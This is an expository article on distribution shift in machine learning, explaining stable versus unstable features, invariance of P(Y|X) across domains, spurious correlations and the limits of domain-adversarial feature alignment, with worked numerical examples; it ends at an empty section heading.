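# Stable and Unstable Features under Distribution Shift: Invariance of P(Y|X) across Domains

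## What can change when a classifier meets a new domain?

A feature of the input is stable if its relationship to the correct answer stays the same from one source of data to another, and unstable if that relationship changes. The distinction matters because people often train a classifier on data from one source and use it on data from another. A hospital may buy a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's patients, and a spam filter trained on last year's email has to sort this year's. Accuracy often falls on the new data, and how far it falls depends partly on which features the classifier uses.

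A classifier takes an input X, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and predicts a label Y, such as the animal in the photograph or the patient's diagnosis. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every pairing of input and label. Textbook supervised learning assumes that the training examples and all later cases come independently from one such distribution. Without that assumption, we need a third variable, the domain E, which many papers call the "environment". A domain can be a hospital, a country, a camera or a year, and each has its own joint distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use.

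Every joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the factorization P(X)P(Y|X), P(X) describes how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label for a given input. In P(Y)P(X|Y), P(Y) is the frequency of each class, and P(X|Y) describes what members of a class look like. Both factorizations hold for any distribution, and they are useful here because they identify the parts that can change between domains.

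### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online deep learning textbook, describes a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used to sort cartoons of them. What counts as a cat does not change, but the classifier estimated P(Y|X) only from photographs, so its estimate may be poor for kinds of input they didn't cover.

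Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. This is a natural assumption in medicine, since diseases cause symptoms and a disease can become more common without presenting any differently. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a team that trains a pneumonia model in August, on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and is still using it in January, when the disease is far more common. Suppose the only symptom is a cough, which 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients have. By Bayes' rule, a coughing patient has a 0.9% chance of having pneumonia when the prevalence is 0.1%, and a 44% chance when it is 8%.

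Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which means that the correct answer for the same input, or the probability of that answer, differs between domains. The textbook chapter's example is soft drink names, which vary by region in the United States. Someone who asks for a "coke" may mean a particular brand in one state and any fizzy drink in another, so a system that interprets such requests must take location into account. Concept shift also happens over time, as diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the meanings of job titles change.

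These categories overlap. The pneumonia case is label shift by definition, yet P(Y|X), the probability of pneumonia given a cough, also rose from 0.9% to 44%. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that a change in class frequencies generally changes P(Y|X). The exception is when the input fully determines the label. P(Y|X) then stays the same, and the change in class frequencies counts as both label shift and covariate shift. Some authors avoid part of the overlap with a narrower definition. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), for instance, reserves "concept drift" for cases in which P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not. Terminology also varies more generally, and González and colleagues list eight names for label shift alone.

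No method can work unless there is some limit on how domains may differ. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which the photographs stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. P(X) is identical in the two domains but P(Y|X) is reversed, so nobody could detect the change from the new photographs without their labels.

### Why ordinary training picks up the background

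Most classifiers are the product of empirical risk minimization (ERM). The risk of a classifier f is its expected loss over P(X,Y), where the loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the true label is y. Since nobody has access to the whole distribution, the training procedure minimizes the average loss over the n examples at hand:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

When the examples come from several domains, ERM pools them without tracking which domain each came from. By its formula, any feature that lowers the average loss is worth using, regardless of why it predicts the label or whether it will keep doing so.

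*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the consequence with a thought experiment that much of the later literature repeats. A neural network is trained to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it reached low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning an association that holds in the training data but may weaken or reverse elsewhere. The word "spurious" can mislead, because the association is not a statistical fluke and is a good guide in the places where the photographs were taken.

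Suppose that cows and camels are equally common in the training data, that 85% of cow pictures have grass and 85% of camel pictures have sand, with the other background in the rest, and that shape and background are unrelated within each species. Now take a blurry picture with a sandy background in which the shape alone makes a cow twice as likely as a camel. The sand multiplies those 2-to-1 odds by 0.15/0.85, which leaves a 26% chance of a cow. "Camel" is the right guess for this data, and a classifier that ignored the sand would do worse on average. On a beach where the two animals are still equally common but always stand on sand, the background carries no information. The trained classifier still predicts "camel" there, even though the chance of a cow is now 67%.

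This account depends on the shape being ambiguous, and in most photographs of cows it is clear. A second common explanation is that neural networks prefer simple features, and a patch of color is simpler than the outline of an animal. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that ERM can go wrong even where neither explanation applies. They divided a standard set of handwritten digits into two classes and gave each image an extra number to stand for a background color. A simple linear boundary could separate the classes using the digits alone. The extra number matched the class in half to all of the training examples, depending on the training set, and in none of the test examples. The more often it matched in training, the worse the classifier did on the test. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the failure to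 a geometric and a statistical imbalance that a spurious correlation creates in the training data. In easy tasks of this type, the linear classifiers they analyzed ignored the extra feature when both imbalances were absent.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona, showed that recognition software found cows in photographs of alpine pasture but missed or mislabeled them in photographs taken by the sea. The study's main data came from twenty camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that stay in one spot, so the background hardly changes between pictures. A classifier had an error rate of 19% on new pictures from the locations it had trained on and 41% on pictures from other locations.

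The problem persists in larger models. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports on a wildlife classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of captioned images. After training on African camera-trap pictures, the classifier reached 84.77% accuracy on African data and 16.17% on American data. The drop cannot be attributed to background alone, because the lighting and the mix of species also differ between the two continents.

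Researchers disagree about how much of such a drop the background explains, even in tests designed to isolate its effect. The CounterAnimal dataset, described in *SwordBench* (2026), sorts pictures of 45 kinds of animal into those with usual backgrounds and those with unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models do markedly worse on the pictures with unusual backgrounds, and the dataset's makers took this as evidence that the models rely on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested the same models by masking regions of the image and observing how the predictions changed. It attributes the drop mainly to other differences between the two sets of pictures: the angle of view, the size of the animal in the frame and confusion between similar species. A drop in accuracy in a new place is therefore weak evidence on its own about which feature failed.

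Backgrounds are only one source of spurious correlation. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types from real datasets of questions about images, and the best of the 15 vision-language models it tested answered 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly. The questions were developed from mistakes GPT-4o had already made, so that figure does not estimate how often such models fail in ordinary use. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) notes that pictures of camels collected in the ordinary way still often show them in deserts. It used generated counterintuitive scenes instead, so that a model could not rely on what usually appears together.

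### Training on several domains

In pictures from a single domain, the cow and the grass both predict the label, so a learning algorithm has little basis for relying on the cow instead of the grass. Pictures from a second domain may provide one. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country have a green background and 90% of those from another do. The association is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which hints that it might vary further elsewhere. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, use a sharper contrast between Ireland, where most cows stand on grass, and India, where many more appear on city streets.

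Standard practice discards the distinctions between domains by mixing their data. MNIST, the set of handwritten digits that researchers use most often, was built from an older collection gathered from different writers under different conditions. The data were shuffled so that the training and test sets contained similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that this makes the two sets more alike but discards information about what is stable from one writer to the next. Data very often come from different users, continents or years, as Kamath and colleagues note, so keeping the domains separate may only require recording where each example came from.

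In domain generalization, the learner receives labeled examples from several training domains, each with its own joint distribution, and must produce a classifier that predicts well in a further domain from which it has no data. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Blanchard and colleagues formally stated the problem in 2011, and Muandet and colleagues named it in 2013. Success can mean a low average loss over domains like those in training, or a low loss in the worst domain that might occur. Nagarajan and colleagues favor the second meaning because typical datasets have only three or four training domains, too few to represent a wider population of domains.

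Domain adaptation, at least in its common unsupervised form, is an easier task because the learner also gets unlabeled inputs from the test domain. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, distinguish it from domain generalization, which allows no access to the target domain and no knowledge of it. The extra inputs are very useful if the developer knows what kind of shift has occurred. Under covariate shift, the developer can train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and use its output to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs. The weight on an example x is the ratio of its probability under the new P(X) to its probability under the old one. The method requires that every kind of input in the new domain had some chance of appearing in training.

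Under label shift, the unlabeled inputs reveal the new class frequencies. Because P(X|Y) is fixed, a classifier flags the same share of sick patients in January as in August, and the same share of healthy ones. Suppose the pneumonia model flags 60% of the sick and 0.04% of the healthy, which comes to about 0.1% of all patients in August. In the January of Lipton and colleagues' example, it flags 5%. The prevalence p must then satisfy

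0.6p + 0.0004(1 − p) = 0.05

which puts p at about 8%, well above the 5% that the model's own output suggests. Their method applies the same reasoning to any number of classes, and it needs no labels from January.

Neither correction is available in domain generalization, where there are no January patients to count. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) concludes that a learner must therefore assume that some statistical property of the training domains also holds in the test domain. Methods differ in the property they assume. This might be the distribution of the inputs, the distribution of inputs within each class, or the probability of the label given the input, and it might hold for all of X or only for some feature of it.

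## What makes a feature stable?

One property that a learner can assume will carry over to new domains is the probability of the label given some feature. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, state this assumption as a definition. A feature X_S is stable if P(Y|X_S) does not depend on the domain E, or equivalently if Y and E are independent once X_S is known:

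Y ⊥ E | X_S

A feature X_U is unstable if P(Y|X_U) depends on E. If a doctor knows the value of a feature for some patient, learning which hospital the patient is in could change the doctor's estimate of the chance of disease if the feature is unstable, but not if it is stable. Many papers say "invariant" instead of "stable".

The feature can be one measured variable, several variables together or a function Φ(X) of the input. Under covariate shift, the whole input X is a stable feature. The definition is more useful under concept shift, when part of the input may still have a fixed relationship with the label even though the whole input does not.

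Other papers use looser wording. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, follow the philosopher James Woodward and call features unstable when they are "differentially correlated with the label" across domains. Read literally, this differs from a change in P(Y|X), because a correlation also depends on how common each value of the feature is. For example, a symptom is stable if it means a 75% chance of disease when present and 25% when absent in every hospital. But its correlation with the disease is 0.50 where half of the patients have the symptom and 0.33 where 90% do. An unstable feature can also have the same correlation in every domain. If a disease goes with abnormal temperatures in one domain and normal temperatures in another, and high and low readings are equally common, the correlation is zero in both domains even though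 P(Y|X) has reversed. The theorems of Bao and colleagues assume that the classes are equally common and that the feature's own distribution does not change. Under these assumptions, the two definitions agree for features with two values.

### A two-bit example

Kamath and colleagues study these ideas with a small model that has a label and two features, each equal to 1 or −1. The label Y takes each value with equal probability. The first feature, shape, agrees with Y 75% of the time in every domain. The second, color, agrees with Y 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in another and 10% in the test domain. Within each class, shape and color are independent.

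The odds of the label given both features are the product of the odds given each feature. In the first training domain, a shape of 1 makes Y=1 three times as likely as Y=−1, and a color of 1 makes it nine times as likely. Together they give odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of 27/28. In the test domain, a color of 1 is evidence against Y=1, so the odds are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3.

| Probability that Y=1 when | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
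|---|---|---|---|
| shape = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| color = 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| shape = 1 and color = 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

Shape is stable, color is unstable, and the pair is unstable because it includes color. Color also predicts the label better than shape in both training domains. If the two domains supply equal amounts of data, color agrees with the label 85% of the time in the pooled set. ERM then produces a classifier that follows color whenever the two features conflict. This classifier is right 85% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test domain, while a classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every domain. Kamath and colleagues calculate a squared loss in the test domain of 0.985 for the ERM predictor, 0.375 for the best predictor based on shape, and 0.5 for one that always outputs zero.

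Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, turns the two bits into pictures. Each handwritten digit gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so a classifier that recognized every digit would still predict the label correctly only 75% of the time. The color code is the final label, flipped at random for 10% of the images in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain. The digit is red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0. Because the color depends on the noisy label and not directly on the digit, it carries information about the label that the digit lacks.

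A classifier for Colored MNIST receives pixels, and the stable feature is a function Φ(X) that the network would have to compute from many of them, such as whether the digit is above 4. The dataset includes artificial label noise to make color the stronger signal in training. Without this noise, the digit's shape alone would determine the label.

Results on "Colored MNIST" are not always comparable, because papers construct the dataset differently. Bao and colleagues use five digits and five colors in each task, and in their test domain the color matches the label 10% of the time. Random coloring would match 20% of the time, so color is nearly useless in that test domain, whereas it is strongly misleading in the two-color version.

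### Combinations, constants and new domains

Patel (2026) points out in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that stability is a property of a set of variables, so checking variables one at a time and keeping the stable ones can fail. Suppose a plant thrives if and only if it gets both sun and water. The pair is stable, since it determines the outcome everywhere. Sun alone is unstable, because a plant in the sun is more likely to thrive in a region where most plants also get water.

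Two features can also be stable separately but unstable together. One of Eastwood and colleagues' synthetic datasets has this property. The label differs from the first feature 75% of the time in every domain. The second feature is a noisy record of whether they differ, and the amount of noise depends on the domain. On its own, the second feature doesn't help predict the label, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the feature's value. It is therefore stable by the formal definition, although the dataset uses it as the unstable feature. Once the first feature is known, the second does help predict the label, but how it relates to the label changes between domains. When the second feature is 0, the label has a 98% chance of differing from the first feature in one training domain and a 25% chance in the test domain.

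Patel shows that recomputing a feature with a one-to-one change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, never affects its stability. Merging values can create or destroy stability. Ignoring color in the two-bit example merges four combinations into two and produces a stable feature, while ignoring water in the plant example turns a stable feature into an unstable one.

A constant feature, which has the same value for every input, is an extreme case of merging. It gives no information about Y, so P(Y|feature) = P(Y), and the feature is stable exactly when the class frequencies are the same in every domain. A constant is therefore stable in the two-bit example, where the class frequencies are always 50%, but unstable in the pneumonia example, where the prevalence rose. The cough is also unstable in the pneumonia example.

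A stable feature is not necessarily useful, since even a constant can be stable. Eastwood and colleagues add the condition that a feature be informative, which it is in a given domain if it and the label are dependent there. A learner needs a feature that meets both conditions, and ideally the most informative of the stable ones.

A classifier built on a stable feature can still have different error rates in different domains. Suppose that, in every domain, patients with a rash have a 50% chance of a disease and patients without one have a 1% chance. The best guess is wrong for about 6% of patients where 10% have a rash, and for about 30% where 60% do. The risk (here, the error rate) is an average over the values of the feature, so it can change when some values become more common. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which P(Y|feature) is identical across domains and the loss still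 varies for this reason. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that the best predictor using only stable inputs has the same risk in every domain, but the proof requires other assumptions besides stability.

Stability also depends on which domains are considered. If color agreed with the label 90% of the time in both training domains, it would be stable across those two but could still reverse in a third. Adding more domains does not always solve this. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of domains that changes continuously with a parameter, and show that a feature can be stable over a quarter of the parameter's range, which contains infinitely many domains, and unstable beyond it. They also give a condition under which two domains are almost always enough. The inputs and labels must have finitely many possible values, and the probabilities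 must be analytic functions of the parameter, which roughly means that their values on any short stretch of the range determine the rest. The two-bit family meets this condition, so any two domains with different levels of color agreement are enough to show that color is unstable. Real domains, such as hospitals or countries, are not guaranteed to meet it, so although training data can show that a feature is unstable, its stability in unseen domains remains an assumption.

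Whether a feature is stable also depends on the label being predicted. Bao and colleagues note that if the task on Colored MNIST were to name the color, the digit's shape would be the spurious feature.

### Values that only one domain contains

The definition compares P(Y|feature) between domains at the same value of the feature, which makes sense only for values that occur in both. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of values that can occur under it. As Patel notes, a domain's data do not constrain the conditional distribution outside its support. For example, if one hospital treats only children and another only adults, their supports for age do not overlap, and we could not tell from any data whether a 10-year-old with given symptoms would have the same chance of disease in both. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require agreement only on the values that the domains share.

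This lets a feature pass the comparison even when its relationship with the label varies between domains. Suppose every hospital prints its name in the corner of its scans. A feature that combines the name with anything else never takes the same value in two hospitals, so it passes automatically. But it is useless at a third hospital, whose name the classifier has never seen. The problem does not arise in the two-bit example, because all four combinations of shape and color occur in every domain, but it easily can with photographs and cartoons, or with scans from different machines.

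Domains that differ a lot help expose unstable features, but their supports are also likely not to overlap. Patel ran into this conflict when trying to build a benchmark from real data, and reports only synthetic experiments.

### Stronger and weaker requirements

The definition requires the whole distribution of Y given the feature to stay the same. A stronger requirement is that the joint distribution of the feature and the label stay the same. Classifiers built on such a feature would have the same error rate everywhere, but Kamath and colleagues point out that the requirement is impossible to meet if the class frequencies change. (Other methods constrain the distribution of the feature itself, either overall or within each class, which is a different kind of demand.)

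Arjovsky and colleagues use a weaker requirement, that only the mean E[Y|Φ(X)] stay the same across domains. For a label with two classes, this is equivalent to keeping the whole conditional distribution the same, because the mean of a 0/1 label is the probability of a 1. The same holds for more classes if each has its own 0/1 indicator. When the label is a quantity, such as blood pressure or a price, its mean can stay the same while the rest of its distribution changes.

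Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three variables. X₁ is random noise with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus independent noise with the same variance, and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. The variance σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. In both domains, the best prediction of Y from X₁ is X₁ itself. The best linear prediction from X₂ multiplies it by σ²/(σ² + ½), which is about 0.95 in the first domain and 0.98 in the second. Under the mean requirement, X₁ is therefore stable and X₂ is not. Under the full definition X₁ is also unstable, because the variance of Y given X₁ doubles from one domain to the other.

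The appropriate version depends on the use. A stable mean is enough for making a single best guess under squared error. But a clinic that wants to know how many patients will have blood pressure above some threshold needs more, because the average can stay the same while extreme readings become more common.

*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) weakens the requirement in a different way. It splits P(Y|X_S), the probability of the label given a set of features, into two components. One depends on the class and must be the same in every domain. The other may change between domains but must not depend on the class, because the learner has no test-domain labels to adjust it with. The features can therefore be useful even when P(Y|X_S) changes.

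### Measuring how unstable a feature is

In real data, no feature will look perfectly stable. Even if shape agrees with the label exactly 75% of the time in three domains, samples might show 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%. Kamath and colleagues warn that a method requiring exact equality is then likely to find no useful stable feature. It helps to measure how much a feature's relationship to the label varies across domains.

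For a label with two classes, the simplest measure is the absolute difference between the two domains' values of P(Y=1|feature), averaged over the values of the feature. In the two-bit example, this is 0 for shape between any two domains. For color, it is 0.1 between the two training domains and 0.8 between the first training domain and the test domain. The average can depend on which domain's feature frequencies are used as weights. For shape and color together, the difference between the training domains is 0.082 with the first domain's frequencies and 0.089 with the second's.

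Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, extend this measure to other kinds of label. They replace the difference in probabilities with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Patel's measure handles more than two domains at once. It represents each domain's P(Y|X_S) as an operator C_e, averages the operators to get C̄, and adds up the squared distances from the average:

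D(S) = Σₑ ‖Cₑ − C̄‖²

If the domains have common support and the kernel (a function that measures how similar two labels are) is suitable, D(S) is zero exactly when the set S is stable. A linear kernel detects only changes in the mean.

These measures all need shared support. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show what goes wrong without it. An average over the test domain's inputs includes values at which the training domain's P(Y|X) is arbitrary, so the average is arbitrary too. Their alternative compares nearby inputs instead of identical ones. It first finds the cheapest way to move the training inputs onto the test inputs, where the cost is the distance moved plus a small penalty that makes the solution unique. This transport plan, γ*, pairs each training input x_S mostly with test inputs x_T close to it. The new measure is the average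 distance between the label distributions of the paired inputs:

E over (x_S, x_T) ~ γ* of W₁( P_S(Y|x_S), P_T(Y|x_T) )

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, and S and T denote the training and test domains. If the two input distributions are identical and the penalty is zero, the measure reduces to the earlier one. Chen and Xia also prove that a classifier's error in the test domain is at most its training error plus multiples of the covariate shift and of this new Y|X shift. The multiples depend on how sharply the classifier's output and the loss can change.

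Chen and Xia tested the bound on data from a competition to predict the heat stability of mutated enzymes, treating each of 180 enzyme families as a domain. They trained a model on 60 families and estimated the bound for each of the other 120. Most of the estimates were slightly above the actual error. The bound also followed the test error closely on Colored MNIST. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it was looser but moved in the same direction as the error. They conclude that a large Y|X shift explains why models in the enzyme competition generalized poorly.

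The new measure is useful for bounding errors, but it can't test stability because it can be above zero even for a perfectly stable feature. Suppose P(Y|shape) never changes, but the share of inputs with shape 1 rises from 50% to 90%. The transport plan must then pair 40% of the inputs with inputs of a different shape. The chance of Y=1 differs by 0.5 between shapes, so the measure is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

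Noisy labels add a further error to the estimate, because the estimator compares individual labels within each pair and two labels can differ by chance. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is zero if the input determines the label, and they bound it otherwise. In the two-bit example, labels from the two training domains differ 37.5% of the time when pairs are matched on shape and 26% of the time when they are matched on color. The bias is therefore large enough to reverse the ranking, and shape would appear to be the less stable feature. Measurement noise or differences in the inputs could likewise account for some of the Y|X shift between enzyme families.

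## How does this differ from wanting features to look alike in every domain?

Stability is a requirement on P(Y|Φ), the probability of the label given the feature. Many methods for handling new domains instead require the feature itself to have the same distribution everywhere, so that nobody could tell from its values which domain an input came from. A third group of methods requires this only within each class. Papers call all three requirements "invariance":

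- Marginal invariance: P(Φ) is the same in every domain, or Φ ⊥ E.
- Class-conditional invariance: P(Φ|Y) is the same in every domain, or Φ ⊥ E | Y.
- Stability: P(Y|Φ) is the same in every domain, or Y ⊥ E | Φ.

Suppose a spam filter checks whether a message contains the word "invoice". Marginal invariance means the word is equally common in every company's mail. Class-conditional invariance means it is equally common in every company's spam, and equally common in every company's legitimate mail. Stability means the probability that a message is spam, given whether it contains the word, is the same at every company.

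The names for P(Φ|Y) and P(Y|Φ) are easy to mix up. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) calls P(Φ|Y) the "label-conditional distribution". *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) uses "conditional label divergence" for a change in P(Y|Φ). The word "stable" is also ambiguous, since *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) applies it to P(Φ|Y).

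Bayes' rule connects the three:

P(Y|Φ) = P(Φ|Y) P(Y) / P(Φ)

If the class frequencies P(Y) are the same in every domain, class-conditional invariance implies both marginal invariance and stability. If they change, no feature can meet both requirements, because P(Φ) and P(Y|Φ) together determine P(Y).

Covariate shift is the special case in which P(Y|X) is the same in every domain for the full input X, and label shift is the one in which P(X|Y) is the same.

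### Features that meet only one requirement

In the two-bit example, color is 1 half of the time and −1 half of the time in every domain, including the test domain, where its relationship with the label reverses. Color therefore has marginal invariance, although it is the unstable feature. Shape does too, but the pair of features does not, because shape and color agree 70% of the time in the first training domain, 65% in the second and 30% in the test domain. A method that selects the most accurate feature with a fixed distribution would reject the pair and choose color, which predicts the label better than shape does in training. The result would be the same classifier as ERM, which is right 10% of the time in the test domain.

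Age can have the opposite problem. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 30% of old patients and 10% of young patients have some disease. At the first hospital 20% of patients are old, and at the second 60% are. Age is stable, since patients of the same age have the same risk at both hospitals. But the disease affects 14% of patients at the first hospital and 22% at the second, and the share of sick patients who are old rises from 43% to 82%. A method that required either P(Φ) or P(Φ|Y) to stay fixed would discard age, because the only function of age that meets either requirement is a constant.

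Now suppose a blood test flags 80% of people with a disease and 5% of people without it, wherever it is used. If 10% of patients have the disease, a patient who tests positive has a 64% chance of being sick. If 40% have it, the chance is 91%. The test is unstable even though its error rates never change, for the same reason the cough was unstable in the pneumonia example. The share of patients who test positive also changes, from 12.5% to 35%.

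| Feature | P(Φ) fixed | P(Φ\|Y) fixed | P(Y\|Φ) fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color in the two-bit example | Yes | No | No |
| Age, when the age mix changes | No | No | Yes |
| Blood test, when the prevalence changes | No | Yes | No |

### How training makes features look alike

Methods that enforce marginal invariance mostly come from domain adaptation, where the learner also has unlabeled inputs from the test domain. This literature calls the training domain the "source" and the test domain the "target". The best-known method is domain-adversarial training, which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) describe in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Their network has a feature extractor that turns the input into Φ(X), a label predictor that predicts the class from Φ(X), and a domain classifier that predicts which domain the input came from.

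The label predictor learns from the labeled examples, and the domain classifier learns from the inputs of both domains. Each adjusts its parameters to reduce its own error. The feature extractor adjusts its parameters to reduce the label predictor's error and increase the domain classifier's. Ganin and colleagues do this by inserting a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged. During training, it also passes back the gradient, which determines how the feature extractor changes, after multiplying it by a negative number. Changes that would have made the domains easier to tell apart now make it harder. If training succeeds, the domain classifier does no better than chance, and the developer discards it before using the model.

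Other methods replace the domain classifier with a direct measure of distance d between the two feature distributions. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) writes the common objective as

minimize (training risk) + α · d( P_S(Φ), P_T(Φ) )

where S and T are the training and test domains and α sets the importance of matching. One popular distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the averages of the features after a kernel has mapped them into a richer space. A method called CORAL matches the features' means and covariances. Developers can also match the features of several training domains to one another, which requires no data from the test domain.

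The justification for these methods is a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues from 2006. Leaving out terms that depend on the sample size, it states that

ε_T ≤ ε_S + d( P_S(Φ), P_T(Φ) ) + λ*

Here ε_S and ε_T are the classifier's error rates in the training and test domains. The distance d depends on how well a classifier of a given type can tell the domains apart. Ganin and colleagues estimate it as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a domain classifier, so it is 0 when that classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no mistakes. The last term, λ*, is the lowest total error a single classifier could have on the two domains together. Training can reduce the first two terms. Measuring λ* requires labels from the test domain, and many papers treat it as a small constant.

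Ganin and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods on product reviews and several image datasets. Feature matching is still in use. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reviews many such methods, but warns that adversarial alignment can hurt when removing the differences between domains also distorts useful features.

### Perfect alignment with every prediction wrong

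*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows with a simple example that a low training error and matching feature distributions do not guarantee a low test error.

The input is a single number x. In the training domain, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when x is above −½. In the test domain, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when x is below 1½. Predicting 1 whenever x lies between −½ and 1½ classifies both domains perfectly.

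Suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every negative x and subtracts 1 from every positive x. The feature is then spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, so no domain classifier could tell them apart. But the label is 1 in the upper half of this range in the training domain and in the lower half in the test domain. At each value, any classifier that uses the feature is right in exactly one of the two domains, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier with no training errors gets every test input wrong.

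The feature extractor caused the failure by merging inputs with different labels. It maps both −0.25 and 1.75 to 0.75, although the first has label 1 and the second has label 0. Before the merge, the relationship between input and label was consistent across the domains, because no value of x occurred in both. The example does not contradict the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues, because λ* is 0 for the original input but 1 for the feature. As Arjovsky and colleagues also point out, λ* depends on the feature, so a method that ignores λ* can increase it.

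Zhao and colleagues propose a bound that replaces λ* with the difference between the two domains' labeling rules, f_S and f_T:

ε_T ≤ ε_S + d(P_S, P_T) + min( E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| )

The first term is the training error, and the second is the distance between the input or feature distributions. The third is the average disagreement between the labeling rules, measured over whichever domain gives the smaller value. This third term is zero under covariate shift, so matching the distributions and keeping the training error low are enough.

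The third term is ambiguous when the domains do not overlap. For the example's original inputs, Zhao and colleagues calculate it as ½ by applying each domain's formula to inputs that never occur in that domain. Extending the formulas with the interval rule, which fits the data equally well, would give 0. This is an instance of the problem Chen and Xia identified with averages over values outside a domain's support. On the aligned feature, the supports coincide, so the term is unambiguously 1.

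### The cost of matching when class frequencies differ

In the interval example half of the labels are 1 in each domain. Zhao and colleagues also prove a result for domains with different class frequencies, which applies to every method that matches features:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ ( d_JS(P_S(Y), P_T(Y)) − d_JS(P_S(Φ), P_T(Φ)) )²

The left side is the total error on the two domains. On the right, d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The first distance measures how much the class frequencies differ between the domains, which no training method can change. The second measures how much the feature distributions differ, which alignment reduces. The bound holds when the first distance is at least as large as the second. As alignment improves, the second distance shrinks and the lower bound on the total error rises.

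A classifier computes its predictions from the feature. If the feature has the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions, and they cannot match the class frequencies in both domains when those frequencies differ. Zhao and colleagues formalize this by first showing that the distance between the two sets of predictions is at most the distance between the two sets of features. They then show that, within each domain, the distance between the predictions and the true labels is at most the square root of the error rate. Finally, they use the triangle inequality to combine these into the bound.

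For example, suppose half of the cases are positive in the training domain and 90% are in the test domain. With perfect alignment, the total error is at least 7% according to the bound, but the true minimum is higher. If the classifier makes no errors in training, it predicts "positive" for half of the test cases, so it must misclassify at least 40% of the test cases. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same class frequencies in an appendix and state that accuracy would be at most 20%, but the frequencies alone imply only that it is at most 60%. Their main point still holds, since a classifier trained without alignment could have done better.

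The bound can also be uninformative. In the interval example, the class frequencies are equal, so the bound gives a minimum of 0 even though the total error is always 1. The example and the bound therefore describe separate ways alignment can fail.

Zhao and colleagues ran domain-adversarial training on four pairs of digit datasets whose class frequencies differ. Test accuracy rose sharply in the first ten or so iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy kept improving. We would expect this decline from the bound, but it could have had other causes, since the experiment did not vary class frequencies alone.

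### Discarding a true cause

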